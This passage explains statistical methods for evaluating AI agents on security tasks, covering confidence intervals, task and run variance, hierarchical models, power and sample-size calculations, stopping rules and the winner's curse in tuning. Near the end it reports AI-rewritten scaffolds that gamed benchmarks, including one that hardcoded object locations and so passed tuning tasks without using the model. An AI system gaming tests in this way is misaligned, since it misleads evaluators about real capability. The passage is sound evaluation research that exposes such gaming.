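where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution. By the Central Limit Theorem (the CLT in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), averages of many independent observations follow this distribution closely.

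If an agent fails all ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a 95% interval from 0% to 0%, as if it were certain that the agent could never succeed. But an agent with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, so its 95% interval from ten runs would contain the true rate only 65% of the time.

| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% |
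| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 60% | 30% to 90% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% |

The *bootstrap* imitates repeating the experiment. A program draws ten results from the ten observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages. If all ten runs failed, every set of draws also consists of ten failures, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the normal approximation.

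The *Clopper–Pearson* interval excludes a success rate only if that rate would make the observed result very surprising. For three successes in ten runs, the interval is 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, an agent would succeed three or more times about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, the agent would succeed three or fewer times about 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually gives a wider interval than necessary. The *Wilson* interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error separately for each possible true rate, so it never has zero width, even when every run fails.

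A *Bayesian* analysis starts with a *prior*, which states how likely each possible success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The resulting *credible interval* contains the true rate with 95% probability, if the prior was reasonable.

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than stated. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend them for small sets. The exact interval is also a reasonable choice for a safety decision, where overconfidence may do more harm than an interval that is slightly too wide.

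An exact confidence interval is valid for ten runs, and its width shows how uncertain the score is. The evalstats package, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. This protects users from methods that fail in small samples, but it would leave readers of AISI's posts with "3 of 10" and "6 of 10" and no indication of how uncertain those figures are.

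### These tasks, or tasks of this kind?

Most evaluations have more than one task, which gives their scores two sources of error. Suppose an agent attempts each of N tasks K times and its success probability on task i is pᵢ. One source of error is that its average result on task i differs from pᵢ by chance, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks is called the *within-task variance*, σ_w². Averaging the results over N tasks further divides the variance by N, so this source contributes σ_w²/(NK) to the variance of the final score.

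The second source of error is the choice of tasks. If the N tasks are a random sample from a larger collection, they may be easier or harder than the collection as a whole. Let σ_b² be the variance of the success probability from one task to another, called the *between-task variance*. The choice of tasks then contributes σ_b²/N. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of the score = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK).

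Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for language model evaluations. Like pass@k, it assumes independent runs.

Only the second term counts if the evaluator wants to know how well the agent performs on these particular tasks. Both terms count if the evaluator wants to generalize to other tasks of this kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two targets *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

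Pi, one of the programming agents that Dhakal and colleagues ran twice on 104 web hacking tasks, gives realistic values for both variances. Pi averaged 50%, and its two passes disagreed on 26 tasks, or 25%. The within-task variance is half the rate of disagreement, or about 0.125. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result with a 50% average is 0.25, which leaves 0.125 for the between-task variance. For a set of 40 such tasks, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

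| Runs per task | These 40 tasks | Tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.6 |

With five runs per task, a score of 50% has a 95% interval of about 45% to 55% as an estimate of the agent's performance on these particular tasks, and about 38% to 62% as an estimate of its performance on tasks of this kind in general. Extra runs can narrow the first interval as much as the evaluator likes, but making the second much narrower requires more tasks.

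The two targets can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same data. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, points out that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the broader universe of similar questions. For an evaluator checking whether a scaffold change fixed failures on a fixed set of tasks, performance on those tasks is the right target. A claim about what a model could do to other systems needs an estimate of performance on the broader universe of similar tasks.

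Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest CTF tasks on every attempt, so there is little doubt about its performance on those six. But if each task counts as one observation, six out of six is also compatible with a model that reliably solves only 54% of such tasks.

The second target also depends on Miller's assumption that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen collection. This is rarely true of security tasks, which evaluators choose because they are available, easy to score or interesting. The Cybench tasks, for example, all come from hacking competitions. At best, a standard error of 6.1 points reflects how much the score might vary across sets of tasks produced by the same process. It doesn't include the difference between competition tasks and real company networks, which may be much larger.

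### How to estimate the two variances

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two sources of error "prediction noise" and "data noise". An evaluator can measure prediction noise by rerunning the same tasks, but has to infer data noise from how much success rates vary between tasks.

The four tasks in the first section, with 5, 3, 1 and 0 successes in five runs each, illustrate the calculation. The results for the first and last tasks never varied. The other two have sample variances of 0.30 and 0.20, so the average within-task variance is 0.125. The four success rates (100%, 60%, 20% and 0%) have a variance of 0.197, but part of that spread is due to chance in the five runs. Subtracting 0.125/5, or 0.025, leaves a between-task variance of 0.172. The average score of 45% therefore has a standard error of 7.9 points as an estimate of the success rate on these four tasks, and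 22 points as an estimate of the success rate on tasks of this kind.

With a single run per task, an evaluator can't calculate the standard error for the particular tasks tested. An agent that solves 20 of 40 tasks may have a 50% chance on every task, or it may always solve the same 20 and never the others. The standard error for those 40 tasks is 7.9 points in the first case and zero in the second. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs for this reason. If the score is used to estimate performance on tasks of this kind in general, however, the standard error is 7.9 points in both cases, and a single run per task is enough to estimate it.

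Lowering the temperature can reduce the variance within questions but increase the variance between them. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, which gives a between-question variance of 1/12 and a within-question variance of 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes 0% or 100%. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4. In this example, a score from a single pass is no more precise than before, and repeated runs no longer help.

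### Why 200 runs are not 200 observations

Five runs of one task all share its difficulty, so they carry less information about other tasks than five runs of different tasks would. If an evaluator runs 40 tasks five times each and the average is 50%, treating the 200 results as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. This is too large for performance on these tasks, where the standard error is 2.5 points, and far too small for performance on tasks of this kind, where it is 6.1 points.

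In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the pooled formula for the standard error but later warn against pooling. GPT-4o scored 22.7% on their 53 questions with 64 runs each, for which the pooled formula would give a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. The interval in their table is ±8.7 points, close to what the two-term formula gives, so they evidently didn't use the pooled formula for their own results.

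The *intraclass correlation* shows how much information repeated runs add. It is the between-task share of the total variance:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

ρ is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. For tasks of this kind, running each task K times multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, compared with the same number of independent results. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and the factor is 3, so 200 runs give about as much information as one run on each of 67 different tasks.

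The same problem arises when tasks resemble one another. CyberGym has about eight tasks per software project, and an agent that does well on one flaw in a program may also do well on the others. If the correlation between tasks from one project were 0.2, the variance would be about 2.4 times that of unrelated tasks, and the standard error 55% larger. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add a term for every pair of results from the same group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

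Clustered standard errors, however, need many groups. Cybench's tasks come from only four competitions, too few to estimate how much results vary between competitions. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when the task set was small, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage.

The steps of a cyber range are even more closely connected, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten runs. Treating these as 320 independent steps would give a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. But three of the runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Treating each run as a single observation gives a standard error of at least about 7 percentage points, even if those seven runs all stopped at the same place.

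A bootstrap can account for grouping by drawing whole groups. To estimate the uncertainty in its time horizons, AISI drew tasks at random and then drew runs within each task. This *hierarchical bootstrap* includes variation both between and within tasks, but it counts some of the within-task variation twice, because the observed differences between tasks already include it. For 40 tasks with five runs each, it would give a standard error of about 6.4 points instead of 6.1. Drawing only the tasks and keeping all five runs of each would avoid the double counting.

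Using a language model to judge the results adds another source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* explains that a judge may consistently favour one system over another, and that only adding more judges, not more tasks, reduces this error.

### Does a high intraclass correlation mean a consistent agent?

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. They consider reliability good when the correlation is at least 0.75 and poor when it is below 0.50. They argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search, they found values between 0.30 and 0.77.

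Their results show why this advice is risky. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent. But the variances in their table imply that two runs on the same question disagreed about 19% of the time for GPT-5 and only about 9% for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o almost always failed.

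The intraclass correlation rose because GPT-5's success rates varied much more from question to question. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time would have a correlation of zero, although most users would call it consistent. Within-task variance is a better measure of an agent's consistency. The intraclass correlation is more useful for deciding how to divide runs between old and new tasks.

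It is also hard to estimate from a few runs. GPT-4o's value on those 26 questions was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean. A more specific explanation is that their formula counts the whole spread of observed success rates as differences in difficulty, including the part due to chance. Their statistical model also assumes normally distributed errors with the same variance on every question. Pass-or-fail results don't fit that assumption, because their variance depends on the success probability.

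### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

If an agent fails a task five times, a simple average treats its success probability on that task as zero. A *beta-binomial model*, the kind AISLE's researchers fitted to their repeated scans, avoids this by also using the results on other tasks. It assumes that each task's success probability comes from a *beta distribution*, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The runs on each task are then independent attempts with that probability. The average success probability is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(a + b + 1).

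An average of 50% and a correlation of 0.5 correspond to a = b = 0.5. This curve is high at both ends, so the agent solves many tasks almost always or almost never. After c successes in K runs, the estimate for a task is

(a + c) / (a + b + K).

*Partial pooling* moves each task's estimated success rate towards the average. A task with no successes in five runs gets an estimate of 8% instead of 0%, and a task with five successes gets 92% instead of 100%. Under the same model, the agent has a 41% chance of solving the task it failed in all five runs at least once in ten more runs.

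Partial pooling works well only if the tasks are similar enough to share one distribution. In the Cyber Apocalypse competition, Palisade's agents couldn't connect to outside machines, so they had no chance of solving many of the challenges. A beta-binomial model would have estimated a small chance of success on those challenges because the agents solved others.

A *hierarchical model* can represent such groups. It usually treats the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, as the sum of separate effects for the AI model, the type of task and the individual task. The effects at each level come from a shared distribution, often a normal one. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI (2025) present software they developed for fitting these models. They criticise Miller's methods for requiring about 20 to 30 data points per group, which expensive agent evaluations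 often don't have.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put the overall score halfway between the two areas, with an interval wide enough to cover both. Results from only two areas give little information about how Claude would do in a third.

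Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical models give stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points, but some of that stability comes from the prior. In the Claude example, the prior gives a 95% probability that the typical difference between an area and the average is less than about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or five percentage points for a score near 50%. The true difference was much larger, and thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior. With only ten runs per area, the prior might have pulled the estimates for the two areas too close together. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative" and recommend checking what results a prior implies before using it. Bowyer and colleagues prefer priors that treat all success rates as equally likely, because more informative priors can introduce bias.

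*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference between two agents only when their credible intervals don't overlap. This strict rule would miss many real differences, because two equally wide 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

When samples are small, two models can differ widely even if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's, so Luettgau and colleagues are wrong to treat such models as equivalent. An agent with 5 successes in 10 runs has a credible interval of 23% to 77%, and one with 330 successes in 600 runs has an interval of about 51% to 59%. The second interval lies inside the first, but the first agent could still be far better or far worse than the second. To show that two agents are equivalent, an evaluator should decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole interval for the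 difference falls within that limit.

Hierarchical models are more convincing when many AI models have attempted the same tasks. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks, so they could estimate each question's difficulty from all the models' answers. In the comparison NIST shows for one of those benchmarks, their method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did. The method requires more assumptions, but the evaluator can check some of them against the data.

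The same approach can reveal differences that an average hides. The models scored about 83% both on reasoning questions about small tables of data and on those about the validity of arguments. On the table questions, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their success varied more between questions. A security evaluator could use this approach to learn whether an agent is unreliable on most tasks or reliably solves some and fails others. But with only two ranges, as at AISI, an estimate of how much success varies between ranges would come almost entirely from the prior.

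## How many runs are enough?

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the decision the result will inform. A single successful run can prove that an attack is possible, but showing that one agent is five percentage points better than another can take more than a thousand runs.

### Looking for a rare success

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task in 5% of runs. It fails n times in a row with probability 0.95^n, so the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success once 0.95^n falls to 0.05:

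n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

which means 59 runs.

The same number gives an upper limit when every run fails. If the true success probability were 5% or more, 59 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below 5%. After n failures the limit is roughly 3/n, and getting it below 1% takes 299 runs. Ten failures give a limit of 26%. (The exact interval for ten failures in the previous section ended at 31% because it was two-sided.)

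A single success among the 59 runs invalidates the bound, and even a fairly weak agent with a true success probability of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one success in 59 runs. An evaluator who wants to allow for one success has to plan 93 runs from the start.

The bound also applies to only one task. If an agent has a 5% chance of success per run on each of 40 tasks, it will fail all 59 runs on about two of them on average.

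### Comparing two agents on one task

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. If s is the standard error of the observed difference, the result is significant when the difference exceeds 1.96s. For 80% of studies to get past that line, the true difference must be another 0.84s above it. The smallest difference that the evaluator can reliably detect is therefore

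δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s = 2.8s.

For two agents with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and n runs each, this becomes

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. At 30% and 60%, the formula gives about 40 runs for each agent. Fisher's exact test is stricter and needs nearly 50.

If two agents have true success rates of 30% and 60%, Fisher's test on ten runs of each would detect the difference only 12% of the time. AISI reported 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 for two versions of Mythos Preview. Even if those were the true rates, the comparison had little chance of reaching significance.

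*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how many runs such comparisons take on a programming task. The agents had to improve code that trains a flight-delay predictor. The score was the improved predictor's accuracy at ranking late flights above punctual ones, on a million flights that the agents never saw. The researchers ran each of three agents 52 times with each of three models.

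| Comparison | Gap, in run-to-run standard deviations | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.9 | 21 |
| Two agents, both using GLM-5.3 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Two agents, both using GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.4 | 113 |

They used the approximation 16 × (standard deviation / gap)², which is the formula above with 2 × 7.85 rounded to 16. When they compared averages of three runs, the weaker of two agents came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

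Even 39 and 113 runs are probably too few for most pairs of agents, because those counts are for detecting the widest gap on each model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also point out that choosing a gap after seeing the results exaggerates it, and they advise planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. The number of runs needed also depends on the test data. On flights from the following year, the larger model's lead shrank to 0.44 standard deviations, and detecting it would have taken 82 runs instead of 21.

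Security tasks are often scored pass or fail. When an agent succeeds about half the time, the standard deviation of its results is about 50 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, or 20 points, between two agents on a single task then takes about 100 runs of each agent.

### Comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks

If both agents attempt the same N tasks K times each, and the evaluator only wants to know which is better on those tasks, all the uncertainty comes from the within-task variance σ_w². The number of runs per task is

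K = 7.85 × 2σ_w² / (Nδ²).

Detecting a 5-point difference on 40 tasks with a within-task variance of 0.125 requires 20 runs per task for each agent (K = 19.6). The 1,600 runs for both agents would cost $16,000 at $10 per run, AISI's average cost with 50 million tokens. With five runs per task, the evaluator could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 points. With one run per task, the minimum rises to 22 points.

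Bjarnason and colleagues did the same calculation for complete passes through their 500 programming tasks. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 9 passes of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, or 15 for 95% power. Detecting a 1-point improvement with 80% power takes 36 passes of each agent, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

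Their table also lists a single pass as enough to detect a 10-point improvement. That assumes the evaluator knows the standard deviation, which can't be estimated from one pass. All these formulas also use the normal approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it makes error bars too small on small benchmarks. When a formula gives a very low number of runs, the evaluator should check it by simulating the experiment.

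Comparing two ways of improving an agent takes more work than comparing two finished agents. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's prompts, notes or tools and keep the versions that score higher. Such a method produces a different agent each time it is run, so they had to repeat the whole process as well as the final test. In the published results they surveyed, the median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 repetitions of each method, and detecting a lead of 1.2 points would take 181. Evaluators comparing elicitation methods face the same problem.

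### When only more tasks help

For a claim about tasks of this kind in general, the evaluator must also allow for the choice of tasks. Let ω² be the variance, from one task to another, of the true difference between the two agents' success probabilities. If both agents have the same within-task variance and K runs per task, Miller's formula for the number of tasks becomes

N = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ_w²/K) / δ².

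Suppose each agent has a between-task variance σ_b² of 0.125 and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. Then ω² is also 0.125.

| Runs per task, each agent | Tasks needed to detect 5 points | Detectable difference with 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,178 | 27.1 points |
| 5 | 550 | 18.5 points |
| 20 | 432 | 16.4 points |
| No limit | 393 | 15.7 points |

Going from one run to five cuts the number of tasks needed by more than half, but further runs reduce it much less. With only 40 tasks, no number of runs would reliably detect a difference of less than about 16 points.

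Miller recommends that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between two models' scores, but it should be 1/12, because each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5. Correcting this reduces the number of questions to 727, which is still far more than most security evaluations have.

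These figures assume *pairing*, which means giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. Some tasks are hard for both agents, and pairing cancels that shared difficulty. If each agent had its own random set of tasks, five runs per task would require 942 tasks for each agent instead of 550 shared by both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired result to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

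Pairing helps most when the agents are very similar. For two versions of one model during training, the same paper estimates that the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much standard error as run-to-run variation. If two versions of a security agent were equally similar, 44 tasks with 36 runs each would be enough to detect a 5-point difference on new tasks. An evaluator testing a small revision therefore benefits from many runs, while one comparing very different agents mainly needs more tasks. A small change to the scaffold can still affect tasks very unevenly, for example if it lets the agent connect to outside machines on some of them.

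Evaluators can easily miscalculate how many tasks a paired comparison needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which two models score 65% and 60%, their results have a correlation of 0.3, and the comparison needs 1,028 tasks for 80% power. Several common calculators return the size of each group in a comparison of two separate groups. An evaluator who only reduces that number to allow for the correlation ends up with half the tasks needed, because the calculation leaves out the second model's variance. Power then falls to 51%.

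### How to divide a budget between tasks and runs

Building a new task can cost far more than running an agent on an existing one, because someone has to set up the system, plant or select a flaw, and check that it can be exploited. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best number of runs per task when the two costs differ.

Let c_t be the cost of a task and c_r the cost of a run. N tasks with K runs each cost N(c_t + Kc_r), so a budget B pays for B/(c_t + Kc_r) tasks. Putting that number into the formula for the variance of a score gives

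variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K) × (c_t + Kc_r) / B.

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on K. One of them, Kσ_b²c_r, grows with the number of runs, and the other, σ_w²c_t/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

K = √[(c_t/c_r) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)].

Suppose a task costs $1,000 and a run $10, so that a new task costs as much as 100 runs. If the two variances are equal, as they were for Pi on the web hacking tasks, the best number is √100, or 10 runs per task. With both variances at 0.125 and a budget of about $44,000, the evaluator could choose among these designs:

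| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 42 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 37 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 22 | 7.6 |

Anything from 5 to 20 runs per task is almost as good as 10, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough to choose a number. If suitable tasks already exist and cost nothing, the evaluator should use as many as possible and run each one once.

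Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. Unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Extra runs were worth the money only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs. In each run, the models wrote a single answer at a fairly low temperature, so security agents on long tasks probably vary more. For Pi, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 29%.

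For a comparison of two agents, ω² replaces σ_b² in the formula. With two nearly identical versions like those in the training example, the best number of runs per task rises from 10 to about 42 at the same costs.

### Using a pilot to estimate the variance

An evaluator needs the variances to use any of these formulas. Miller suggests estimating them from earlier evaluations. Another option is a *pilot*, a small first round of runs. Two runs per task are enough to estimate the within-task variance from how often their results differ.

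*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 on some attempts but not others. The within-task variance was about 0.053, less than half the 0.125 assumed above. For an agent like this, detecting a 5-point difference on 40 tasks would take 9 runs per task instead of 20.

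A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of within-task variance, though. If the true variance is 0.125, two runs on each of 40 tasks will give different results on about 10 tasks, but chance could easily make it 5 or 15. Depending on that count, the evaluator would plan from 10 to 30 runs per task. Planning for the high end is safer.

A pilot can also show which tasks need more of the remaining runs. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks, reduces the variance of its total score by giving more runs to the tasks whose results vary most. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and a completely predictable result on another 20. Running only the uncertain tasks would give the same precision with half the runs. But two matching results don't show that a task is predictable, since an agent with a 50% chance of success produces them half the time. Every task should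 therefore get several runs before the evaluator shifts runs to other tasks.

If repeating every task is too expensive, the evaluator can repeat a random selection. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, using recorded results for 880 programming tasks. They took one run of each task and a second run of 220, and counted how often the two runs disagreed. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave a narrower interval on average than spreading the same 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The method suits large benchmarks, since for 40 tasks with ten repeated, one of the paper's formulas gives an interval of about ±21 points even if no runs disagree.

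### Why the stopping rule comes first

If an evaluator runs an agent until it succeeds and then reports one success divided by the number of runs, the result will overestimate the agent's success rate on average. For a true success probability of 30%, the reported rate will average 52%, because a lucky early success ends the test before later failures can lower the rate. This stopping rule is fine if the only question is whether the agent can solve the task, since one success proves that it can.

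To estimate the success rate, the evaluator can fix the number of runs beforehand. Another option is to stop after a fixed number of successes, r, and use

(r − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the total number of runs. For r of at least 2, this estimate is correct on average. With r = 3, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time needs ten runs on average.

Comparisons have a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good agents, testing for a difference after every ten runs of each, up to 100, and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The evaluator will wrongly declare one agent better about 19% of the time instead of 5%, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. Adding runs only when the first result is disappointing also raises the error rate, to about 8% with two checks.

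An evaluator can check results early and still limit the risk of a false winner by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter threshold for each. Five checks, each with a threshold of 0.01, keep the total risk to at most 5%. Cheng and colleagues also cite statistical methods whose intervals remain valid however often the evaluator checks. In their own method, they choose every run before seeing any results.

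### What to do when the number is too high

The table collects the numbers for common decisions. The last four rows assume a within-task variance of 0.125.

| Decision | Tasks | Runs per task, each agent | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a success probability is below 5%, if every run fails | 1 | 59 | 59 |
| Show that it is below 1%, if every run fails | 1 | 299 | 299 |
| Tell a 30% agent from a 60% agent on one task | 1 | 40 | 80 |
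| Estimate one agent's score on new tasks to within 10 points | 58 | 5 | 290 |
| Detect a 5-point difference on 40 fixed tasks | 40 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Detect a 5-point difference on new tasks, for two nearly identical versions | 44 | 36 | 3,168 |
| Detect a 5-point difference on new tasks, for two quite different agents | 471 | 10 | 9,420 |

At $1,000 per task and $10 per run, the last comparison would cost about $565,000. Few evaluators could pay that, and many could not find 471 suitable tasks. They can still run a smaller study if they first work out the smallest difference it could detect. With 40 tasks and five runs each, the smallest detectable difference is about 10 points on those tasks or 19 points on new ones. If the decision depends on a smaller difference, the study isn't worth running in that form.

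A more detailed score may help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that a long agent run often returns a single pass or fail, and suggests getting more information from each task. In a cyber range, the evaluator could count completed steps. But an agent that completes more steps may be no more likely to complete the attack, so the evaluator should use this score only if the steps matter to the decision.

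Some decisions don't require ranking the agents. In tests by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, keeping the best of three attempts improved the median result by 0.0081 on their scale, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to the larger model. A defender who can reliably check each result may therefore get a good patch from three attempts without knowing which agent is better on average.

Using fewer runs is harder to justify for a safety decision, because too few can make a dangerous agent look harmless. If an evaluator can afford only ten runs of a cyber range and all ten fail, the agent might still succeed in up to a quarter of attempts. Someone deciding whether to release the model should plan for that possibility, or pay for more runs if a smaller upper bound on the success rate would change the decision.

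## How can evaluators elicit fully without inflating the score?

Evaluators have to try many scaffolds, prompts and settings to find the most a model can do. The more they try, the more likely the best score is partly luck. They can avoid this inflation by choosing the setup on one set of tasks and runs and measuring its score on another.

### Why the best of ten setups looks better than it is

Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good setups on the same 40 tasks, with one run per task. If the within-task variance is 0.125, each score has a standard error of 5.6 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring setup will look about 8.6 points better than it is.

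Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. It grows slowly, so even with 100 setups the winner's score would be only about 14 points too high. Running each task five times instead of once cuts the bias for ten setups from 8.6 to 3.8 points.

Some setups are usually better than others. If an evaluator tries ten setups whose true success rates have a standard deviation of s, and each score has an independent error with standard deviation e, the winner's measured lead over the average setup is about 1.54 × √(s² + e²) on average. The real share of that lead is s²/(s² + e²). With s and e both at 5.6 points, the winner's measured lead averages 12.2 points, but its true success rate is only about 6 points above the average setup's.

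Rerunning the best-scoring setup on the same 40 tasks removes the bias from lucky runs. But its prompt may also happen to suit those tasks, and fresh runs don't remove that bias. Only *held-out* tasks, which the evaluator did not use to choose the setup, can correct for it.

For example, suppose the ten setups are equally good on tasks of this kind in general, but on any single task the success probabilities of two setups typically differ by 20 points in one direction or the other. The winner's score would be too high by these amounts on average:

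| Runs per task when choosing | On the runs used to choose | On fresh runs of the same tasks | On held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 points | 1.3 points | 0 |
| 20 | 3.9 points | 3.0 points | 0 |

More runs per task reduce the total bias, but most of what remains comes from the tasks, so fresh runs correct less of it.

### How much of a tuned gain is real?

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in programs that let a language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions. The models sorted questions by type, sorted bank customers' queries and solved school maths problems. The program kept a rewrite if it scored higher on the same small set of examples. With 16 examples, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out examples. With 256 examples, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

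The bias matters most when there is little room for improvement. In a further test with 16 examples, the models started from instructions that were already good. The program reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other. None of these tasks involved agents. Hu and Tang expect the bias to be larger for agents because their runs are more random.

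*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that use an AI model to rewrite an agent's scaffold. The researchers disabled any tricks that worked only on the benchmark and counted the resulting drop in the score as overfitting. They also gave the original scaffold as much computing as the new one used, to see how much of the gain came from the extra computing alone. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for an average of 14%. In a simulated household, one rewritten scaffold completed every task used for tuning without calling the language model, because it contained a list of where objects usually are.

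Overfitting was much rarer on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark and the closest of the four to security work. There it explained about 5% of the gain on average in five cases. But in two of them, the new scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks, although Ding and colleagues had found no tricks in it and no effect from extra computing. Evaluators therefore need to test a scaffold on new tasks even if they find no tricks in it.

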